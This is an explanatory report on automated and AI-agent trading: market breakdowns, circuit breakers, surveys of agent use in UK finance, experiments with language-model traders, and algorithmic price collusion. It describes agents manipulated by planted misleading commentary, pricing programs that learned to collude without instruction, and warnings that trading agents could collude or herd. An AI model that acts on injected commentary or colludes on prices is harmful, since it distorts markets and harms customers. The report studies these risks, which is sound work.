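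Between 2001 and 2011, exchanges in many countries began renting out space next to their computers, which cut the time an order takes to arrive. This increased automated trading for reasons that had little to do with how turbulent a market was at the time, so *Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality* uses the change to estimate the effects of automated trading across 42 stock markets. More automated trading improved liquidity and made prices reflect information better, but it also raised short-term volatility.

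Hasbrouck and Saar, by contrast, found that fast activity on the American exchange Nasdaq was associated with lower short-term volatility, smaller gaps between buying and selling prices, and more waiting orders, both in normal conditions and while prices were falling. Such associations don't establish cause. *What Do We Know About High-Frequency Trading?* (2013) makes this point about the previous decade, when fast trading and liquidity both grew. The most convincing studies use a change in the market's own rules or equipment, as the 42-market comparison does.

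Averages are also a poor guide to a crisis. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (2018), Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues examined the largest 0.1% of ten-second price changes in a sample of Nasdaq shares. They found little sign that fast traders had caused these moves, and on average the fast traders absorbed other traders' buying or selling. But they did so only when one stock moved by itself. When several stocks had extreme moves at the same time, the fast traders took more liquidity than they supplied.

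Risk limits could explain the difference, through the same averaging that steadied the grassland plots. Equal positions in 16 stocks carry four times the risk of a single position if the stocks move independently, but 16 times the risk if they all move together. A firm with a fixed risk limit can therefore hold only a quarter as much when stocks fall together.

*High Frequency Trading* (2019), a research bibliography, quotes two studies linking automated trading to volatility. Chung and Chuwonganant found that, over two decades of US share trading, stock returns became more sensitive to market-wide volatility as fast trading spread. The other study found that when the Swiss central bank dropped its cap on the franc without warning on 15 January 2015, automated traders withdrew liquidity and added to the franc's volatility, while human traders did the opposite.

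Fast programs therefore seem to correct small, local errors well but to stop doing so when the whole market moves at once. Crash frequency alone would not show this, because local errors are far more common.

### What a trading pause does

American regulators' main safeguard against extreme price moves in individual stocks is the Limit Up-Limit Down rule, a circuit breaker introduced in April 2013, after the 2010 flash crash.

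1. A computer averages the prices of a stock's trades over the past five minutes. The result is the reference price, which changes only when the average has moved by at least 1%.
2. The rule sets a band around that price. For shares of large companies that cost more than $3, the band is normally 5% on either side. For most other shares above $3 it is 10%. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day.
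3. Exchanges refuse to carry out trades outside the band. If the cheapest seller is asking the lowest permitted price and still finds no buyer, a 15-second clock starts. The same happens if the highest bidder is stuck at the top of the band.
4. If nobody fills or withdraws those orders within 15 seconds, the stock's home exchange pauses trading for at least five minutes, collects new orders, and restarts with an auction.

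If a share's reference price is $100, it can't trade below $95, however many programs are trying to sell. A fall caused by a brief mistake stops there, because a buyer who thinks the share is worth $100 has 15 seconds to take the offer.

The rule limits how fast a share can fall, but not how far. A share that drops steadily by 1% a minute never reaches the edge of the band, because the five-minute average stays only about 2.5% above the price. After an hour, the share would have lost 45% without a pause. Most of Johnson's ultrafast events wouldn't trigger a pause either, because a 1% move is well within a 5% band.

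The rule had its hardest early test on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening. It paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the paused securities were funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders can keep such a fund's price in line only by comparing it with the prices of the shares it holds, which is difficult when some of those shares are paused or have not yet opened. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Pausing a security protected it but removed information that traders needed to price others.

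Pauses may also bring selling forward. Someone who wants to sell and sees the price nearing the limit that triggers a pause has a reason to sell before trading stops. If enough people sell early, they push the price toward the limit, which economists call the magnet effect.

From 4 January 2016, China stopped all share trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index hit both limits that first day. It hit both again on 7 January, reaching the second within half an hour of the opening and only minutes after the first halt ended. The regulator suspended the rule that night. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues model market-wide limits of this kind and find that they can raise volatility and make a fall to the limit more likely.

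The United States also has market-wide limits, at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. The market hit the first limit on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but never reached the second. Trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The first two limits are six percentage points apart, compared with two in China, so traders had less reason to rush when trading resumed. A working group that included the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market. But the exchanges run the system they were judging, and the Federal Reserve's emergency measures in the same weeks may also have had a calming effect.

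Volatility usually falls after an extreme moment whether or not trading stops, so a calmer market after a halt is weak evidence that the halt helped. In a 1994 study of single-stock halts on the New York Stock Exchange, Lee, Ready and Seguin therefore compared each halt with a similar price move at the same time of day that had not led to one. On the first full day after a halt, volatility was 50% to 115% higher than after the matching move. People decided on those halts, often because of pending news, and the halts lasted much longer than five minutes, so the study doesn't show whether today's short automatic pauses work.

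The evidence that trading halts work is better for accidental crashes than for sales that many people want to make. The five-second halt of May 2010 worked because buyers existed and needed a moment to return, but a halt can't create buyers.

### Traders or rules

It is hard to credit the traders with the low breakdown rate of 2010 to 2013, because regulators were changing the rules in those years. From June 2010 they tested five-minute trading pauses for single stocks, a simpler forerunner of Limit Up-Limit Down. They also banned the placeholder quotes that had let shares trade for a penny, and required brokers to check orders against risk limits before sending them to an exchange. Gao and Mizrach date the decline in breakdowns from an earlier reform, Regulation NMS, which took full effect in 2007. It generally stops an exchange from trading at a worse price than another exchange is displaying.

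Small changes in market design can matter too. According to the *High Frequency Trading* bibliography, Chakrabarty and colleagues studied an exchange that began to delay orders by a fraction of a second. Afterwards, buying and selling prices moved closer together, waiting orders grew, and traders cancelled fewer of them. Traders could still pursue their own profit, but the delay made some ways of doing so less attractive.

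The breakdown rates for American shares reflect both the traders and the rules, so we can't use them to estimate how often a population of competing programs would break down if it had to rely on competition alone. The nearest comparison is the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025, which no common circuit breaker interrupted, but cryptocurrency traders also borrow far more relative to their stake than share traders do.

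### How far AI agents trade today

Programs with fixed rules already place most orders in large stock markets without a person approving each one. AI agents that run on language models are much less involved. The best figures come from a survey of British firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator of financial firms and markets, published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded. Of the 105 that answered the detailed questions about agents, 80% had deployed them. A firm could have agents at several levels of autonomy.

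| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but with human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two percent of the 105 firms is about two firms. Most agents help staff with office work or write code. No more than 9% of firms used, or planned to use within a year, agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

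JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, describes a survey in which nearly half of firms regularly used generative AI.

The British figures are self-reported, and the regulators present them as evidence only about the firms that took part. The figures leave out people who let an AI agent trade from a personal account, as well as cryptocurrency traders outside the regulated system. If an agent recommends trades to a busy employee who always agrees, the agent would count as decision support, even though it is making the decisions in practice.

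The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had said in June in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but "that could change quickly".

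Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the committee, has been warning about this for longer. In a 2024 speech, Hall described "deep trading agents" that might collude in ways that are hard to detect or make volatility worse (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The 2024 and 2026 warnings are compatible with the 2025 statement because they concern what agents might do once firms let them trade.

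The committee's concern extends beyond trading. Suppose a million customers of one bank each allow an agent to move £10,000 to whichever bank looks best. If the agents all react to the same news, £10 billion could leave the bank in minutes, even though every agent did what its owner wanted. Banks and regulators would have less time to respond than in a run by people, who need time to hear the news, decide what to do and log in.

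Agents that don't copy one another's decisions can still fail together if they depend on the same suppliers. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024, and three companies accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes a European Central Bank study that identified the same risk. Institutions can share this risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks, since a faulty update could disable one firm's fraud checks and another's trading system at the same time.

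Traders already behave in correlated ways without AI agents making the decisions. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Some of them reduced their borrowing that autumn, which seems to have helped push up French bond yields, though other markets were little affected. If those funds handed their decisions to agents built on the same few models, they would behave even more alike and there would be less time to intervene.

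Keeping a person in charge of every action is the simplest protection, and most firms now do this for trades. Breeden doubts that it will remain realistic as agents take on more tasks. People may also lose the ability to step in, a risk that Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* calls "collective forgetting". Breeden raises the possibility of guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is helping to test how AI agents behave in simulated markets through a collaboration called Project Logos, because they do so little real trading that could be studied.

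## Experiments with language models as traders

When researchers first replaced human traders with language models, the models mostly traded more calmly than people. Later experiments used other models, instructions and markets, and in some of them the price crashed.

### A herding test with few herds

Traders herd when they ignore their own information and copy other people's trades. Cipriani and Guarino (2009) tested for herding in an experiment with 32 finance professionals in London. Hansen and Lee reran the experiment with four language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025): Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

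Eight traders deal in an asset that is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. They act one at a time. Each can see the earlier trades and gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50, rises after a purchase and falls after a sale.

In one version of the game, following the hint is always the best choice. The models did so, buying on good hints and selling on bad ones, in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another version, the price reacts more slowly, so copying others is sometimes profitable. The models followed their hints in 97% of decisions in that version, and the professionals in 51%. The models made the same trade regardless of the hint in at most 9% of decisions, compared with 12% to 19% for the professionals.

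The models avoided herding largely by ignoring what other traders' actions revealed, which is also a mistake. In one round, a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52. An agent with a bad hint reasoned that the asset still had a 30% chance of being worth 100, so it was worth 30 and a bargain. But the earlier sales were evidence that other traders had also received bad hints. Combining that evidence with the agent's own hint gives a chance of about 7%, so the agent was willing to pay about twice what the asset was worth. In the slow-price version, copying other traders would have been the best choice in 37% of decisions, but the models never did it.

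Two changes made the models behave worse. When Hansen and Lee told them when copying is profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version and earned about four times as much. A firm that tunes its agents for profit would also push them toward herding. The second change was to the colours of the hints, from white for good news and blue for bad to red for good and green for bad. Claude 3.5 then got every decision backwards and Llama 3 began to herd, although the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four models, was unaffected.

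The experiment tests only one way that behaviour can become correlated. Hansen and Lee deliberately leave out the possibility that many firms use the same model and therefore make the same trade without copying anyone.

### Bubbles with some models and not others

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses a market of twenty traders, who each start with cash and four shares. A share pays 0.7 per round on average and cash earns 5% interest, so a share is worth 0.7/0.05, or 14. The organisers buy back every share at that price at the end. All the traders know these figures, yet human groups usually create a bubble, driving the price far above 14 before it crashes.

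Most of the six models that Henning and colleagues tested kept the price close to 14. A year later, Ouyang and Sui ran nearly the same market with fourteen models in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) and found a much wider range. The table gives the typical distance between price and value (the square root of the average squared gap) in Henning and colleagues' 30-round markets and Ouyang and Sui's 20-round markets.

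| Traders | Rounds | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 20 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30 | 5.1 |
| Grok-2 | 30 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20 | 0.03 |

Even the worst model strayed only about half as far from correct prices as people did, which supports the finding that language models produce smaller bubbles. But not all language models price assets correctly. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 come from the same company and are the same size, yet one produced severe bubbles and the other produced almost none. A firm that updates its model could therefore change how its agents trade without meaning to.

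The bubbles grew because the agents expected price rises to continue. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, after a 10% rise in the latest round, the agents' forecasts were about 1 percentage point higher for the current round and 6 points higher for ten rounds ahead. People make the same mistake, but the models traded on their forecasts, whereas investors often trade little on the ones they state. During bubbles, some agents reasoned like entrants in Keynes's newspaper contest, writing in their notes that the share was overpriced and that they planned to sell it to someone else later.

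Prompts that encouraged agents to chase rising prices also enlarged the bubbles, and prompts that directed agents to the share's value shrank them. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require prompts that direct agents to value. However, an agent's owner who expects a bubble to last has a reason to prefer prompts that encourage chasing rising prices.

Losses may not correct an agent's strategy either. In the simulations in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), agents kept to the strategy in their instructions even when it lost money. Friedman's mechanism would then have to work through the owners, who can withdraw their money or rewrite the prompt but may react more slowly than the agents trade. In one run, two agents posted messages praising a share, and four agents instructed to follow the crowd bought it. The price rose to 10% above value, then fell back after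 the first two agents reversed their message. The value investors profited by selling near the top.

### When the accurate forecaster joins the crowd

Some models do change strategy when it pays. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested fifteen models in a market where six agents forecast the next price and their forecasts determine it:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

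The 3 is the dividend and the 1.05 reflects 5% interest. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is 193, so a forecast far from the fundamental value can still be nearly correct if everyone shares it. Agents earn money for accurate forecasts and nothing if they miss by more than 7. An agent that forecasts 60 while the others forecast 200 therefore earns nothing, even though 60 is the fundamental value.

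Five of the fifteen models produced bubbles when six copies of the same model traded together. A bubble was defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Four of the five models produced bubbles in every run, while human groups had produced them in five of six runs. Three models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, kept the price at or near 60. The other seven produced no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

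More reasoning did not always reduce bubbles. Qwen3-14B produced them only when its step-by-step reasoning was switched on. Saxena and colleagues suggest that models of middling ability are the most prone to bubbles, because weak models don't extrapolate trends well enough to start one and strong models work out the fundamental value.

Six different models then traded in one market, though only two of them had formed bubbles on their own. Of 50 runs that differed only in their random numbers, about half had a bubble. In six runs, the first half (25 periods) was fairly calm and the turbulence came later, so a calm first half did not show that a market was stable.

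To see how the accurate models had joined in, the researchers placed one of them among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. Brock and Hommes had modelled this switching in 1998, and Hommes is one of the researchers here. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually. It steadied the price somewhat and earned 320 per period, while the Qwen agents earned 406. Gemini predicted the other agents' forecasts and adjusted its own to match. It made the price swings larger and earned 536 per period, while the Qwen agents earned 388.

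If money flowed to the more successful of these two agents, it would flow to the one that destabilizes the market. This only partly tests Friedman's claim, because agents in this market earn money by forecasting, not by trading. None of them can profit from selling an overpriced asset, which is how Friedman expected speculators to bring prices back down.

### Errors that do not average out

A market can cope with many bad traders if their mistakes cancel out. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the mistakes of language models cancel out.

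Suppose that each of N agents makes an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total error is then the sum of N terms of σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as the number of agents, N, grows, but the second part does not depend on N.

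To measure ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They subtracted the part of each trade that the price gap explained and compared what remained across models. For a single model, the remainder had a variance of 0.021, of which the models shared 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48.

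| Agents | Variance if errors were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.00021 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.000021 | 0.0100 |

A thousand such agents are no better at cancelling errors than about two independent ones.

The correlation was higher between more capable models. A rating based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, together with whether two models came from the same company, explained 47% of the variation in correlation between pairs. Replacing the rating with an exam score raised this to 58%. Coming from the same company made no detectable difference by itself, so buying models from several suppliers may not provide much protection.

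This pattern warrants caution. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Weaker models may also correlate less because they answer more erratically. The remainder includes sensible reactions to the trend or the analysts, and two good traders should agree about those. Finally, the shared part is ρ times σ², so a more capable model could raise ρ and still lower that product by making smaller errors.

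Agreement among models can help a market when their information is good. Ross and colleagues built a market in which an asset's value jumps from 100 to 120 and later drops to 90. The models received a noisy estimate of that value, and the other traders traded at random. The more random traders the models replaced, the closer the price stayed to the value. Random traders are easy to beat, though, especially for models that receive an estimate of the value. The size of the models' trades mattered more than their ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, left the largest pricing error because it traded least on the gap between the price and the estimated value.

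The researchers then had every agent read eight misleading comments in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling agents to use a lower one. The pricing error now grew as models replaced random traders. With models alone, it was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% to 68% of the models' trades pushed the price towards value, compared with all of them under neutral commentary.

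The test is deliberately extreme. No agent had a source that contradicted the commentary, and a few value investors with their own research could have profited by taking the other side. Each setting also had only three runs. Still, the result fits the formula. Mixing models from different companies removes the errors that come from a company's training, but not those that come from all the agents reading the same thing.

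### From a small sale to a flash crash

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) produced crashes without misleading any of the agents. They measured how three models decide, then simulated hundreds of agents that followed the measured rules. (Saxena here is Nitesh Saxena, not the Maxime Saxena of the forecasting experiment.)

Each model answered questions about 108 situations, three times each. It held 300 shares, which it had either just bought or was holding at a 3% loss, and it saw how the price had moved over the last five minutes. Without any news, the models followed quite different rules:

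- GPT-5.6 Luna never traded.
- DeepSeek V4 Flash often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money. After a 6% fall it did so in 89% of cases.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash bought after falls in up to 67% of cases if it had just bought its shares, but sold in up to 33% if it was losing.

The simulated market trades one stock, worth $100 a share, for an hour. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. If an outside seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price should stop falling when value traders buy 200 a second. This happens at $97.50, or 2.5% below $100. In the simulation, the price fell 2.6%.

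Wang and Saxena then added agents that each held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, about as long as one published trading system needs to reason. They counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The same sale caused a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% with 300. Those 300 agents owned only 90,000 shares in total, fewer than the market had just absorbed. But the first fall put them at a loss, some sold, and the lower price led others to sell. Luna agents added nothing to the fall. Gemini agents bought some shares as the price fell, and it took 800 of them to cause a crash in 92% of runs.

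The agents did not all decide at the same moment, so most could see the effect of earlier sales. This prevented overshooting among the price-correcting agents in the first section, but it doesn't help here, because agents that sell when the price falls respond to other agents' sales by selling too.

In another test, the outside seller was larger and faster, and the price fell 9.2% without any agents. It fell 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents deciding every four minutes, and 35.9% when they decided every minute. A simple calculation comes close to these figures. The outside seller sells 733 shares a second. If 400 agents sell all their shares within four minutes, they add 500 a second, and value traders will buy enough to match the combined selling only at a price about 15% below value. If the agents sell within one minute, they add 2,000 a second, and the price has to be 34% below value. Faster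 agents deepen the fall because the value traders in this market do not speed up with them, so the price would fall less in a market with equally fast buyers.

The 94% crash rate is uncertain because each rule is based on nine answers per situation. When the researchers redrew those answers at random, the share of runs that crashed ranged from 40% to 100%. The 17.3% figure is more certain, with a range of 15.8% to 18.1%.

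Wang and Saxena also tested false news. All three models tended to sell everything after an alarming, unconfirmed report, and a few hundred such agents were enough to crash the simulated market. The crash did not happen when agents waited for a second source to confirm the report. Mixing the three models hardly helped, because they all reacted this way. Mixing did help in the test with the larger outside seller, where the market fell 12.8% instead of 17.3%, because a third of the agents used Luna, which does not sell when prices fall.

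### Rules that stop agents and rules that make them sell

In the same simulation, the researchers can repeat a crash with and without a trading halt, so they can test halts more cleanly than in real markets. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Rule | Smaller outside sale | Larger outside sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without limits | 6.7% | 17.3% |
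| Agents place no new orders for ten minutes after a sudden fall | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| An agent stops trading once it has lost 3% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause modelled on Limit Up-Limit Down | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Stopping the agents eliminated nearly all the damage they did. Both rules work without querying the language model, which would take minutes to respond. The exchange's trading pause helped less, because the agents sold over several minutes and the exchange's reference price fell along with the market.

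A stop-loss order, which sells automatically once a loss reaches a set level, made things far worse. With a trigger at 3%, the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents' losses past 3%, and their orders went out at once instead of waiting for the next decision. If all 400 agents sell in the same second, their 120,000 shares cut the price by $48 even at the market's calmest setting. Yet to an individual owner, selling after a 3% loss may look as cautious as only stopping trading, or even safer, since it gets the owner out of the position.

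Halting agents also helped after bad news that was true. When the share's real value dropped by 8%, agents without limits pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With both halting rules, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

The halts also happened without a shock, because the agents' own trades moved the price enough to trigger them. In an hour with no shock, the rule against new orders stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A looser trigger reduced these false alarms.

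These results probably overstate how well the halts work. The rules stop the agents while the value traders, who never leave this market, keep buying. In the real crashes of 2007 to 2025, the buyers withdrew. The simulation accounts for this only in part, by letting each sale move the price up to five times as far when the market is turbulent. Testing whether halting the agents is enough would require simulated buyers who can also withdraw.

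Wang and Saxena checked the code of seven published trading systems built on language models and found that none enforced a loss limit or a position limit outside the model.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how each market turns trades into prices. In Ross and colleagues' market, the price moves by the average net purchase per agent, so a thousand agents that each want to buy ten shares move it no further than one would. This has the same effect as each agent trading less when others join, which is the remedy that the seven price-correcting agents lacked. The market therefore can't show what happens when there are too many agents. In Wang and Saxena's market, every extra agent brings 300 more shares that it might sell, but the number of buyers is assumed to stay fixed.

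The agents also had different information. Hansen and Lee's traders had a hint and a price that earlier trades had already corrected. Ross and colleagues' agents received an estimate of the asset's value. Wang and Saxena's agents saw only a recent price change and their own profit or loss, so they had to base their decisions mainly on a falling price.

A model's reaction to falling prices can also depend on its prompt. Under the original prompt, Luna agents did not react to falling prices, and 400 of them never turned the smaller outside sale into a flash crash. When Wang and Saxena instead gave the agents five investor personalities, including a trend follower, 400 Luna agents turned the same sale into a flash crash in every run.

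All or most of these experiments share several limitations. A real market would have both human and AI traders, but the experimental markets don't mix them. They run for an hour or a few dozen rounds, too short for money to move from losing strategies to winning ones, which took centuries in Scholl and colleagues' simulation. Wang and Saxena's agents follow fixed rules and can't learn from a crash. Language models' training data also covers bubbles, including the classic experiments that these studies copy. Ouyang and Sui point out that some of the human-like behaviour may be imitation, though an imitated bubble would still move the price.

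The number of agents needed to cause a crash also depends on the size of the market. A sale of about $12 million lowered the price in Wang and Saxena's market by 2.6%, which is typical of a thinly traded share. In their false-news test, a market five times deeper crashed only with about five times as many agents, or 1,500. They compare this with the more than 150,000 accounts for agent trading that Robinhood, an American broker for individual investors, had reported by September 2026. About 1% of those accounts would be enough, but only if they all held the same share and followed the same model's decisions, which nobody has shown. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, none of the studies it covers has applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents.

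The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a market for these tests in Project Logos, which it runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a design in which asset managers that run on language models will divide money between investments under controlled conditions, alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The comparison should help to separate the effects of language models from those of automation in general. The project's poster also lists tests of the agents under stress and of ways to change their behaviour. When the BIS last updated its description, on 4 June 2026, the project was still under way and had no results.

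## AI agents that set prices, share resources or work in teams

In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that both copies cost more than a million dollars and kept watching the prices. According to Eisen, quoted in Adweek, a seller called profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, and some hours later bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

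Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath undercut its rival very slightly. Bordeebook's rule would suit a seller that doesn't have the book and would need to buy profnath's copy to fill an order. But applying both rules once multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so prices rose 27% a day.

Profnath was asking $1,730,045.91 when Eisen's lab first looked, according to Eisen's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. The table starts from these prices and applies the two rules.

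| Round | Profnath's price | Bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 2 | $2.78 million | $3.54 million |
| 3 | $3.53 million | $4.49 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

The calculation fits what happened. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* reports that both prices were close to $2.8 million the next day. Prices peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). Profnath then noticed and lowered its price.

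If one seller charges *a* times its rival's price and the rival charges *b* times the first seller's, each round multiplies both prices by *ab*. Prices shrink towards zero if *ab* is below 1, stay the same if it is 1, and grow without limit if it is above 1. Taking turns steadied the price-correcting agents in the first section, but it doesn't help here because each seller follows the other upwards.

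Tying a price partly to something other than the other seller's price helps. If bordeebook had charged $20 plus half of profnath's price, each round would have halved the distance from equilibrium, and both prices would have settled at about $40. Fifteen used copies were on sale at the time from $35.54, but neither seller's actual rule used their prices.

### High prices that hold

Pricing programs can also settle on prices that harm customers. In Bertrand competition, the standard economic model of price competition, sellers set prices simultaneously and buyers favour the cheaper sellers. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is the competitive price, because sellers would undercut anything higher. If the same sellers compete repeatedly, a higher price can last, provided they punish anyone who cuts it.

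Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per period at a high price and 6 at a low one. A seller that cuts its price alone earns 14 for one period, after which both charge the low price for two periods and then return to the high one. If a seller values each period's profit at 95% of the previous period's, its two options are worth:

- holding the price: 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200
- cutting it: 14 + 0.95 × 6 + 0.95² × 6 + 0.95³ × 200 = 196.6

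The seller does better by keeping its price high. If it valued the next period's profit only half as much as this period's, keeping the price high would be worth 20 and cutting it would be worth 21, so the high price would not last.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple learning programs arrive at such punishments by trial and error. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each of two sellers chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period. Its table therefore had 225 rows, one for each pair of remembered prices, and 15 columns, one for each price it could charge next. Each cell estimated what that choice would earn in the long run. After every period, the program updated the cell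 it had just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the value of the next period's profit relative to this one's, which is 0.95 in the example. The programs start by choosing prices at random and gradually shift to the price with the highest estimate. Once a rival has learned to punish price cuts as in the example, the estimate for cutting the price moves towards 196.6 and the estimate for holding it moves towards 200.

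To measure collusion, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit per seller after learning, π_N the profit at competitive prices, and π_M the profit if one monopolist set both prices. If the sellers would earn 100 each under competition and 150 under a monopolist, and they actually earn 140, Δ is 80%. The economists tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%.

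For one combination examined closely, both prices stayed constant in 64% of sessions, alternated between two levels in 24%, and followed longer cycles in the rest. In about half the sessions, each program was playing a best reply to the other. On average, a program could have earned only 0.2% more by switching to its best reply, so the high prices were not simply mistakes.

When one program cuts its price, the other cuts too, and both then return gradually to the high level. This punishment is the negative feedback that makes the high price locally stable. Lowering δ to 0.35 reduced the profit gain from over 80% to 16%, as expected for sellers that give little weight to future punishment. The gain rose slightly at even lower values of δ, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect on how fast the programs learn.

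These programs learn slowly. At the midpoint of the combinations, they took 850,000 periods on average to settle. A shop that changed its price every minute would need about 590 days, and one that changed it daily would need more than 2,300 years. Prices start to rise much earlier, but the shop would charge many random prices while its program learned. The simulated market is also far simpler than most real ones, though some collusion still occurred with three or four sellers and with unpredictable demand.

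Other learning programs do settle at competitive prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested all 28 pairings of seven standard algorithms, including each with itself, in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings were close to the competitive price. In one exception, two copies of the same algorithm kept prices near the maximum. Reaching competitive prices could take as long as learning to collude. The median time was about 600,000 periods when neither program used its rival's prices to work out what it would have earned at other prices.

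### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for these effects in a real market. German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. No public record shows which stations use it, so the economists identified likely users by finding stations whose pricing changed abruptly in at least two ways within four weeks, such as changing prices more often and reacting faster to rivals.

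Two of the economists summarize the results in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). About 20% of stations appeared to have adopted the software. Adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when every station had adopted the software than when none had. The effect was much weaker for stations without local competitors, which suggests that the software softened competition and did not merely improve demand forecasts.

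Well-run stations may be more likely both to buy software and to earn higher margins. To allow for this, the economists based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, which is less likely to depend on a single station's manager.

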